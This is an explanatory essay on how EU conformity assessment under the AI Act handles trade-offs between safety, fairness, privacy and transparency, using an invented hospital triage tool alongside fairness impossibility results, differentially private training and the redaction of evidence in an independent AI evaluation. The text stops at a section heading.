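# Trading off incommensurable requirements when certifying an AI system

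## What certification asks of an AI system

Conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets specified requirements. Lifts, toys and medical devices have long had to undergo it before sale in the European Union, and the Union's law on artificial intelligence (AI) extends it to AI systems. A system that sorts patients, scores loan applicants or recognises faces has to satisfy several requirements at once, chiefly safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and the assessor has to combine the findings on all of them into one verdict.

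Better testing would not remove the main difficulty, which is that no agreed unit measures all four requirements. A system that becomes safer but protects privacy less well is not clearly better or worse than before. Philosophers call this incommensurability. An assessor facing such a case must still decide, because the supplier is waiting for an answer and the law requires one.

### Who assesses, and against what

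The vocabulary of certification comes from ISO/IEC 17000, a family of international standards. Kuch and Kirmes explain it in *AI Certification* from the standpoint of their employer, the German accreditation body. The standards distinguish assessors by their relation to the product. A first party is the organisation that supplies it. A second party has an interest in it as a user, such as a hospital testing a tool before buying it. A third party is an independent body whose competence and impartiality an accreditation body has checked. Only an accredited third party may certify, so a supplier that tests its own system and declares the result has carried out a conformity assessment but not, in the strict sense, a certification.

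An assessor needs criteria to assess a product against. In EU product law, the legislature sets general goals, called essential requirements, and leaves the technical detail to standards. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes the process. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations, which are private associations, to draft harmonised standards. A product that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, which lets the product circulate throughout the EU. Manufacturers may prove conformity in other ways, but these cost more and take longer, so most follow the standards.

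For AI, most of these standards do not yet exist. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated on 21 October 2026. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month. The others were still in development, including prEN 18228, the draft on risk management.

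According to Kuch and Kirmes, assessors still lack an agreed measure of bias in a dataset and an agreed threshold for acceptable bias. The same is true of robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are disturbed or hostile. Two competent bodies could therefore test the same system and reach different results. For complex models such as deep neural networks, they expect assessors to work indirectly for now, by auditing the supplier's management system and monitoring the model in use.

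They regard all this as a gap that science and standardisation can close. Gornet and Maxwell are more doubtful that this can be done for fundamental rights. They argue that whether a system has violated someone's right depends too heavily on context for a technical standard to certify in advance, and that a court must decide it. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one. A laboratory can measure the difference between two groups of patients, but it cannot determine by measurement how large a difference is acceptable. Kuch and Kirmes expect standards to supply both. A certificate can confirm measured levels and that the system stayed within limits somebody set, but the limits themselves have to be justified in a different way.

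### Which systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its full set of product requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics or credit scoring. It can also be a product covered by one of the existing product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must undergo third-party assessment.

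The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who assesses AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III. Of these, only biometric systems (point 1) may involve a notified body under the Act itself. A notified body is a third-party assessor designated by a member state. A provider (the Act's word for the supplier) may either assess its own biometric system or use a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards in full. It must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part, or if no standards exist and the Commission has issued no common specifications in their place. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system.

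Providers assess their own systems, without a notified body, for everything covered by points 2 to 8 of Annex III. When standards are missing, the maker of a face-recognition system must use an outside assessor, while the maker of a credit-scoring system still assesses its own system, with less guidance. The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8.

Products under Annex I follow the procedure of their own sector's law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote this part of Article 43 in July 2026. The sectoral procedure now also covers the provider's quality management system. If a product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards skip third-party assessment, they can still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A system that falls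 under both Annex I and Annex III follows the procedure of the product law.

That last rule matters for hospitals. Point 5(d) of Annex III, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and under that listing alone the supplier of a triage tool would assess it itself. But such a tool may also be a medical device. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a triage system that meets the conditions of the product route counts as high-risk by that route. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer whom Eglovitch interviewed, says this covers roughly Class IIa and above in the EU's device classes, since those devices need a notified body. The law firm Osborne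 Clarke adds that the draft cites a system for prioritising emergency-department patients as high-risk even when it performs no formal clinical assessment. Two similar tools could therefore enter use in hospitals after different checks, one approved by an independent assessor and the other assessed only by its maker.

In an outside assessment under the AI Act, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, as set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. Much of what it judges is the provider's own account of the tests and the choices behind them, so the assessment involves less laboratory work than the word "certification" suggests.

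None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus moved the Annex III date to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I date to 2 August 2028, and the European Union cited the late arrival of standards as one reason. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. No later amendment has moved the dates. The European Parliament still gave both in October 2026, and on 24 November Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, repeated the December 2027 date for a related duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain organisations must complete before using a high-risk system.

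The rules for medical devices may still change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law and other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that the Act's duplicate duties can be dropped. A separate reform of the device regulations, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, would go further and handle the AI requirements inside device law. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association of German testing bodies warned that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. The warning should be read with some care because the association's members make their money from testing, but Lölfing also describes the plan as making device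 law the main set of rules.

### "Appropriate balance" and "acceptable" risk

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires a provider to consider the requirements together. The Digital Omnibus did not change this article. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and adopt measures against them. The provider must repeat this process throughout the system's life. Article 9(3) limits the process to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. The next two paragraphs set the standard for the measures, and applying each paragraph requires judgment.

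Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider the effects of applying the requirements in combination, so as to minimise risks "while achieving an appropriate balance in implementing the measures to fulfil those requirements". The balance concerns the measures used to fulfil the requirements, so the wording does not permit a provider to leave a requirement unfulfilled. It settles little else. Suppose a provider can protect patients' records better by training its model on less detailed data, but the model then overlooks more emergencies. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider this effect, but it contains no unit for comparing the protected records with the overlooked emergencies, no ranking of the two, and no test for when a balance is no longer appropriate.

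Article 9(5) concerns residual risk, the risk left after the provider has applied all its protective measures. Both the residual risk from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" must be "judged to be acceptable". A system can therefore fail because of one intolerable hazard, even if its total risk is low, or because it has too many hazards that are each tolerable. The wording leaves open who makes this judgment. For a triage tool that is not a medical device, the company that wants to sell it initially does so.

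The second condition is harder to apply because it assumes that someone can assess the hazards together. Gornet and Maxwell note that the Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Probability is measured from 0 to 1, but the Act provides no scale for severity. An assessor can estimate how often a tool will overlook a heart attack and how often an attacker will learn that a patient's record was in the training data. To combine the two into an overall residual risk, the assessor would also need to know how bad one harm is relative to the other, and neither Article 9 nor the definition provides a way to compare them.

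Other parts of Article 9 do not fill the gap. Article 9(5) requires providers to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, then inform and train the people who will use the system. This ranks kinds of measures, not the severity of harms. Article 9(8) comes closer by requiring providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. In effect, this requires acceptance criteria, which are levels fixed in advance that a system must reach on a requirement. But the provider chooses the metrics and levels, and a separate threshold for each metric gives a separate pass or fail, without establishing whether a wide margin on one may excuse a narrow miss on another.

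A scale for rights does exist elsewhere in the Commission. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a May 2026 note that the expert Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research directorate. Applicants for EU research funding who follow the note rate their AI system's impact on each fundamental right as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and serious the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard it is to undo. The method produces no number and no average across rights. Mantelero also criticises the existing practice of assessing every right through a data protection assessment, because the whole decision is then justified in data protection terms, which hides the reasoning about the other rights. The note is written for researchers and carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance,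 so a provider cannot cite it as the missing scale for Article 9. It also would not work as that scale, because the method does not establish that a "high" impact on privacy is as bad as a "high" impact on health.

### Four requirements and what their measures miss

Safety, fairness, privacy and transparency are a convenient grouping of what the Act and data protection law protect. The Act's chapter on high-risk systems is organised differently, by topics such as data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and much of the law on privacy is in data protection law. Each of the four requirements is broad, and any single number measures only part of it. A tool that sorts emergency patients into urgent and not urgent can illustrate which part.

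**Safety.** A system is safe to the extent that its use does not lead to injury or death. The obvious danger with a triage tool is that it will send an urgent patient to the waiting room, so one measure of safety is the number of missed urgent cases per 10,000 patients. This measure gives the same weight to a patient who waited an extra twenty minutes without harm as to one who died. It also excludes false alarms, so a tool that marked every patient as urgent would score a perfect zero, even though patients who could not wait would be in the same queue as everyone else.

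**Fairness** requires that a system not serve some groups of people worse than others without good reason. The measure here is the gap, in percentage points, between two patient groups' missed-case rates. A group's missed-case rate is the share of its urgent patients that the tool sorts as not urgent. The safety measure's denominator is all patients, so the safety figure can be small even when the gap is sizeable. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients are urgent, 750 from one group and 250 from the other. If the tool misses 1% of the first group's urgent cases and 5% of the second's, it misses 20 of the 10,000 patients, and the gap is 4 points.

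Rates of 21% and 25% would also give a gap of 4 points, because the measure does not reflect the level of care that both groups receive. A provider could close the gap by making the tool worse for the group it serves better. The measure also leaves out groups that nobody thought to compare. Measuring the gap requires data on who belongs to which group, which can include sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus inserted into the Act, allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must also follow safeguards, such as deleting the data once they have corrected the bias.

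**Privacy** is the protection of information about people from those who have no right to it. Machine-learning models can reveal information about their training records, and a standard test measures how well an attacker can tell whether a particular person's record was among them. If half of the records in the test come from the training data, blind guessing is right 50% of the time, so an attacker who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 6 points. (Some researchers instead report the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which doubles the figure in this set-up.) Because the figure is an average, it can hide a handful of patients with rare conditions whom the attacker identifies almost every time. It also depends on which attacks the testers tried, and a stronger one might succeed more often. The test does not cover stolen databases, staff who look up their neighbours,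 or whether the patients agreed to the use of their records.

**Transparency**, finally, means that people who have to check or contest a decision can find out how the system reached it. An assessor can measure it by giving a reviewer a sample of past decisions with the system's records, and calculating the percentage whose reasons the reviewer can reconstruct. This is the only one of the four measures on which a higher figure is better. A reconstruction can be convincing but wrong, because the reviewer may find a good medical reason for a decision that the model based on something else. And even if a reviewer can reconstruct the reasons in an afternoon, a nurse may not be able to follow them in the thirty seconds available at the door, and the patient may not be able to follow them at all.

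### The running example: a triage tool

The following case and its numbers are invented. A supplier has built a triage tool in four configurations, A, B, C and D, and could submit any of them for certification. N is the hospital's present practice, in which nurses sort patients without the tool.

| | Safety: missed urgent cases per 10,000 patients | Fairness: gap in missed-case rates between two groups (percentage points) | Privacy: attacker's advantage over guessing (points) | Transparency: decisions whose reasons a reviewer can reconstruct (%) |
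|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| **B** | 30 | 3 | 4 | 95 |
| **C** | 32 | 6 | 1 | 60 |
| **D** | 32 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| **N** (no tool) | 40 | 5 | 0 | 90 |

*Lower is better in the first three columns, higher in the last.*

These figures are assumed to be exact. A real assessor would have estimates with margins of error, and the margin on the fairness gap could be wide if one of the groups is small. Subtracting a fairness figure from a privacy figure would be meaningless, even though both are in points, because the points measure different things. A point of fairness is one more urgent patient missed per hundred in one group than in the other, and a point of privacy is one more correct answer per hundred by an attacker.

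N scores 0 on privacy because nobody has trained a model on the patients' records, so an attacker has no training data to ask about. The hospital's files could still leak in the usual ways. N's 90% on transparency is based on the nurses' notes, which can be after-the-fact rationalisations, as a model's records can. The table includes N because the hospital keeps it if the assessor rejects all four versions. Under N, nurses send 40 urgent patients in every 10,000 to the waiting room.

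## Checking whether the requirements really conflict

Among the four versions of the triage tool, A misses the fewest urgent patients, B has the smallest gap between groups and the clearest records, and C reveals the least about the people in its training data. None of the four is best on everything, but a fifth version might be. These figures therefore don't prove that the requirements conflict or that the assessor has to give something up, though a supplier could present them that way.

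In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, Petersen (2021) says two values conflict when nobody can comply with one without violating the other. The article's example is a sentencing algorithm that predicts reoffending more accurately than judges do, but whose workings the company keeps secret to protect its profits. Petersen assumes for the sake of argument that no equally accurate and more transparent algorithm is available, but an assessor has to check whether this is true.

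An apparent conflict can arise in three ways, and each takes different evidence to establish:

- Mathematics rules out any system that satisfies both requirements. The evidence is a proof, plus a check that its assumptions hold for the system in question.
- The designs tried so far fail to satisfy both requirements, though another design might succeed. The evidence is a record of a serious search.
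- The measures conflict, though the values behind them do not. The evidence is a second measure, justified on its own merits, on which the conflict disappears.

The distinction affects what the assessor does next. If the requirements provably conflict, more engineering is a waste of time and someone has to choose between them. If only the known designs fail, the assessor can ask the supplier to look for a better one. If the measures are at fault, using them to choose between the configurations would mean giving up something valuable just to improve a score.

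### A conflict that no design can remove

The best-known proof concerns three measures of fairness. Suppose a tool marks each patient as urgent or not urgent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients marked urgent who are urgent. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of urgent patients whom the tool misses, the missed-case rate from the running example. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-urgent patients whom the tool marks as urgent. It seems reasonable to want all three to be equal for two groups of patients.

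Take a group of *n* patients, of whom a share *p* is urgent. This share is the group's base rate. The group contains *pn* urgent patients, and the tool finds (1 − FNR) × *pn* of them. These correct alarms make up a share PPV of all alarms, so the number of false alarms is the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the false alarms by the number of non-urgent patients, (1 − *p*)*n*, gives the false positive rate:

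FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that the three measures constrain one another. The identity follows from counting alone, so it holds for every tool that sorts people into two classes, however the supplier built it. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rate must also differ, because *p* is the only other variable on the right-hand side. The following figures assume a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups.

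| | Group 1 (base rate 0.2) | Group 2 (base rate 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent patients | 200 | 400 |
| Urgent patients found | 140 | 280 |
| False alarms | 35 | 70 |
| Non-urgent patients | 800 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | **4.4%** | **11.7%** |

The supplier can shift this inequality from one measure to another but cannot remove it. To bring group 2's false positive rate down to 4.4% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 74% of that group's urgent patients. With the same FNR instead, the tool's alarms would have to be right 91% of the time in group 2 and 80% of the time in group 1, which would give a nurse reason to trust an alarm more for a patient in group 2.

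The two standard exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. The identity also allows a tool that never raises a false alarm, even if it misses some urgent patients. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. It requires the probabilities to be accurate within each group, and the average score to be equal across groups both for people who have the predicted property and for people who do not. A tool can meet all these requirements only under the same two exceptions.

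Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants and found that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended. With those rates, a tool that met Northpointe's standard had to have unequal error rates.

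The identity still applies when the tool is adjusted separately for each group. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a common cut-off of 0.50 gives false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3% for two groups, and false negative rates of 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to the first group's, but the groups then differ more in the share of positive predictions that are right. From these figures, the identity implies base rates of about 50% and 30%, and the second group's share of right positive predictions falls from 68.5% to about 54%, while the first group's stays at 73.1%.

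This conflict matters less in practice if approximate equality is enough. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that it usually is for practitioners, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be satisfactory in some settings. On five real datasets, they found many models that met all three criteria within a small tolerance. In the table's example, if the PPV is 0.78 in group 1 and 0.83 in group 2, and the FNR is 0.28 and 0.33, the false positive rates are 5.1% and 9.1%. No measure differs by more than 5 points, although one group's base rate is twice the other's. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on this line of work, including experiments on 18 datasets, to argue that the impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-off.

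This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the groups' base rates must come closer to being equal or the tool must come closer to perfect prediction. A conflict that is unavoidable at a tolerance of zero may therefore disappear at 5 points. An assessor should ask for the tolerance before accepting that the theorem applies. Even if the conflict disappears, the identity only shows which combinations of error rates are arithmetically possible, and somebody still has to build a tool that achieves them.

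Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question a different assumption, that base rates are fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to a tool, as taxpayers do when an audit becomes likelier, an institution can set different penalties for each group so that both comply at the same rate. All three measures can then be equal, but two people who receive the same decision may face different consequences because they belong to different groups. This approach is of little use in triage, because the way a hospital sorts patients does not affect whether they have heart attacks.

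The fairness column of the running example measures only the gap in missed-case rates, and the identity does not make that gap unavoidable. The supplier of A could close it by using different cut-offs, though this would mean more false alarms or less reliable alarms. The impossibility theorem therefore does not excuse A's 4-point gap. It does show that the assessor cannot demand equality on every fairness measure and has to decide which one fits the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Triage is closer to screening, which supports the choice of measure in the example.

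### Dominated configurations and the Pareto frontier

Before weighing requirements against each other, the assessor can remove dominated configurations. A configuration is dominated if another is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. A dominates D because D misses 32 urgent patients where A misses 20, has a gap of 6 points where A has 4, and lets a reviewer reconstruct 20% of decisions where A allows 60%. They are equal on privacy, at 6 points. B and C also dominate D. The assessor can reject D without converting the requirements to a common unit, because choosing A, B or C instead gives up nothing on any requirement.

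The remaining configurations form the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other available configuration dominates. Here it consists of A, B, C and the hospital's present practice, N. N has the worst safety figure but stays on the frontier because it has the best privacy figure. Moving from any of these to another worsens performance on at least one requirement.

Dominance depends on which columns the table includes. If only D ran on old computers, a hospital without money for new ones might have a reason to want it, and compatibility with old computers should then have its own column. Dominance also assumes that the differences are real, and a one-point lead may not be real if the estimate has a three-point margin of error.

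More seriously, a frontier drawn from four configurations shows only what one supplier has tried. For some pairs of goals, mathematicians can calculate the true frontier. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) does so for data features from which a designer removes information about group membership. The difference in base rates sets the slope of the trade-off between fairness and predictive signal, and removing group information both overall and within each outcome class removes all of the predictive signal. A supplier that has reached this frontier cannot get past it with more work. No comparable calculation exists for a whole triage tool, with its clinical thresholds, staff and records, so the assessor has to rely on a search.

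The search should begin with whatever the supplier held fixed. The supplier may have kept an older model's settings when it changed the training method, started from a model trained on the wrong kind of images, or given every user the same access to explanations. Changing any of these could lead to a better design, and studies of private training give examples of the first two. The supplier has to measure all four requirements again after each change, since a change that improves the disputed pair may worsen the other two. An independent assessor should not redesign a product that it will later judge, but it can ask for the record of this search and refuse to accept a trade-off without one.

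Failing to find a better design doesn't prove that none exists, so a conclusion that two requirements conflict in this way should include a date and a list of the alternatives that failed.

### Private training and accuracy for small groups

Hospitals have good reason to want models that reveal little about individual patients, and the standard way to limit this is differential privacy. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by only a limited amount. Formally, a training procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *x* and *y* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

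Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A lower ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1 a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it, leaving δ aside. At ε = 5 the limit is about 148 times.

The usual method for private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, each record changes the model's parameters. DP-SGD shrinks any change above a set size, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise. Records from patients in a small group often produce large changes because the model does not yet fit them well, so clipping can most reduce the influence of the records that the model most needs to learn from. In experiments from 2019 onwards, private training reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. But a 2023 study attributed the harm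 mainly to reusing settings tuned for ordinary training.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested that reply on six datasets, including income, bar exam and rearrest records and two sets of images. They set ε = 5 and tried up to 384 combinations of settings for the private models. Private training lowered overall performance, but its effect on the gap between groups varied by dataset and measure. On the Adult income dataset, it widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Tuning the private models' settings often gave a better combination of performance and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the harm. Tuning also weakens privacy, because each trial run uses the same people's records.

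Changing the method has helped more in some tests. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, examined methods that adjust the clipping limit during training. As the model comes to fit the majority well, the majority's pushes on the model get smaller, the limit shrinks with them, and the minority's records lose almost all influence. In their simplest example, 60% of data points are near 0 and 40% are near 1, so the true average is 0.4, but the existing method arrives at 0. Zhao and colleagues set a minimum for the limit. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy for the worst-served class by more than 10 percentage points over the method without a minimum, and by 5 points over a constant limit, while keeping the formal privacy guarantee. The classes were digits and items of clothing, so the size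 of the gain may not carry over to patients. The results do show that part of the apparent conflict with privacy came from a particular clipping rule.

Medical research has left much of this question unexplored. A review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), found that the effects of differential privacy on fairness depended heavily on context, and that almost none of the studies used methods designed to protect small groups. A supplier can also vary the kind of images used in pretraining. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) tested chest X-ray classifiers at ε ≤ 1 on 120,068 images from five collections, and found that the kind of pretraining images affected the trade-off more than the pretraining objective did.

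Some studies find almost no conflict. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025), overall accuracy on the Adult and Law datasets was nearly the same with and without private training. This is encouraging for a supplier with similar data, but overall accuracy can hide a large drop for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the tool's accuracy for that group falls by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point.

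Suppose the triage supplier produced C by retraining A with DP-SGD. Privacy improved from 6 points to 1, the gap between groups widened from 4 points to 6, and missed urgent cases rose from 20 to 32. This pattern is familiar, but the research gives the assessor no reason to treat these particular figures as fixed. It does give the assessor reason to ask the supplier whether it retuned the settings for private training, which clipping rule it used, and what data the model was trained on before the hospital's records.

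### Explanations and bias tests

An explanation gives an attacker more information than a bare answer does. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) reviews attacks in which explanations of the features behind a prediction helped outsiders work out whose records a model had learned from, and others in which attackers used explanations to build close copies of a model. Protecting privacy also conflicts with explanation, because a supplier that adds noise to data or masks sensitive details makes it harder to tell whether an explanation is trustworthy.

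These attacks show that the risk exists, but its size for a given tool has to be measured on that tool. The tester can run the same attack twice, once with predictions alone and once with explanations as well, and compare the results. The risk also depends on who receives the explanations. If only hospital reviewers can see them, an outside attacker gains nothing from them unless the records leak. In the running example, B is better than A on both privacy and transparency, so more of one does not always mean less of the other. C is more private and less transparent than B, but that comparison alone does not establish that the explanations caused the difference in privacy.

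Testing for bias requires data on who belongs to which group, and collecting it conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. Datta and colleagues describe this problem in the United States, where credit law generally stops lenders from collecting demographic information about applicants, leaving them without the data to check their own decisions for bias. The EU's AI Act allows a limited exception for such data.

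The supplier can reduce the data only so far before the test becomes too small to detect a difference between groups. Suppose the tool misses 5% of the urgent patients in the smaller group and 1% in the larger one. If the hospital can identify 250 urgent patients from the smaller group, the margin of error on the 5% is roughly 3 points either way, and the test can detect the 4-point gap. With 50 patients, the margin is about 6 points, and the test can't distinguish the gap from no gap. Different software wouldn't change this, but the supplier can reduce the loss of privacy from the extra records by keeping them apart from the training data, limiting who can see them and deleting them after the test.

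The privacy column of the triage table covers only attacks on the model, so a supplier could collect the ethnicity of every patient in the city for a bias test without changing its privacy figure.

### Conflicts between measures

Datta and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such gaps. They believe that computer scientists have replaced fairness, privacy and transparency with mathematical stand-ins, and that many of the tensions practitioners report are between the stand-ins. For example, they cite a proof that any classifier that satisfies differential privacy and exactly meets popular fairness criteria must be trivial, meaning that it does nothing useful. Yet few patients would call a tool unfair because the missed-case rates of two groups differed in the third decimal place. A useful classifier that satisfies differential privacy may therefore preserve almost all of the fairness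 that the criteria are meant to capture, even though it can't meet them exactly.

An evaluator can also miss a real conflict because the figures look good. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues that resampled hiring data to give both groups the same base rate. The usual measures then showed the groups as nearly equal, but data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%. Resampling had changed the records but not the discrimination behind them. The 2026 paper reports at least two fairness measures in each of its eight evaluations, because a single measure can hide the trade-off that a practitioner most needs to see.

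Some requirements also have better measures than others. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 63 publications and found that fairness had the most developed measures of the seven principles in the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. So if a supplier reports a conflict between fairness and transparency, the transparency figure is more likely to be the problem.

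Datta and colleagues are right that an assessor should not mistake a measure for the value it represents. But a supplier can easily abuse their argument, dismissing almost any unwelcome conflict by blaming the measure and finding another on which its product does better. The assessor can guard against this by requiring the supplier to justify the new measure without referring to the result. For example, the supplier could explain that the new measure counts delays that injured patients, while the old one also counted harmless delays. The assessor should then apply the new measure to every configuration, including those the supplier did not put forward.

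### Evidence withheld for the sake of safety

Transparency can also conflict with safety when the evidence that would let outsiders check a system could help someone do harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, faced this problem when studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and might help rival developers move faster.

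In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the reasoning behind that finding.

No theorem makes this conflict unavoidable. Publishing a document in full may help competitors, but a company can choose who sees it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them report evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence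 that it could and could not discuss. This is better than silence or an unexplained verdict. A notified body under the AI Act works similarly when it reads technical documentation that the public never sees.

The arrangement reduces the conflict by asking the public to trust the evaluator's judgment. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against relying on such trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and reach their own view, trusting only that the evaluator is not lying. Publication would also let companies learn safety practices from one another and expose evaluators who were too friendly to their clients. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. But if publishing evidence makes the whole industry safer, safety is a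 reason for disclosure as well as against it, and calling the case "transparency against safety" concedes part of the company's argument.

Companies also have a commercial interest in withholding information. Publishing information that could accelerate other developers might shorten the time left for safety work, but it would also help the company's competitors. In its own update, Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could be useful to malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot tell from a redacted page which reason applied. An assessor with access to the full text can, and should ask the company to justify each important redaction separately, so that redactions protecting trade secrets are not mistaken for safety measures.

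## What it means for requirements to lack a common scale

Suppose the supplier of the triage tool has searched seriously for a better design and found none. With D rejected, the assessor has to compare A with B. A misses ten fewer urgent patients in every 10,000, but B is better on fairness, privacy and transparency.

An assessor who can't decide which of two AI systems, A and B, is better may say that they "can't be compared". This could mean that no single unit measures both safety and privacy, that A and B can't be ranked, or that no comparison of any kind holds between them. It is easy to show that there is no common unit, and people often take this as proof that the systems can't be ranked.

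### Scales, rankings and relations

A common scale would have to be cardinal, meaning it has a unit and measures the size of a difference as well as its direction. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) reserves the word "incommensurable" for values that no such scale measures. For the triage tool, a cardinal scale would give the number of missed patients that a one-point drop in the attacker's advantage is worth. The scale would not need a meaningful zero, because a trade-off requires only differences. On the Celsius scale, for example, twenty degrees is not twice as hot as ten, but the difference between them is a definite amount.

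One configuration can be better overall than another even if the requirements have no common scale. Suppose A misses 20 urgent patients and gives an attacker an advantage of 6 points, while an otherwise identical version misses 300 and gives an advantage of 5 points. Neither dominates the other, and nobody knows how many missed patients a point of privacy is worth, but A is clearly better for emergency triage. Two configurations are incommensurable if neither is better overall and they are not equally good, so incommensurable requirements do not always produce incommensurable configurations.

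Saying that two configurations are incomparable is a still stronger claim. It means that no positive relation of value holds between them. "Better than" is a positive relation because it ranks one thing above another, while "not better than" leaves their ranking open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that philosophers traditionally recognised three positive relations: better, worse and equally good. If these are the only ones, incommensurable configurations are also incomparable, but if there is a fourth, they could still be comparable.

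### Better for what?

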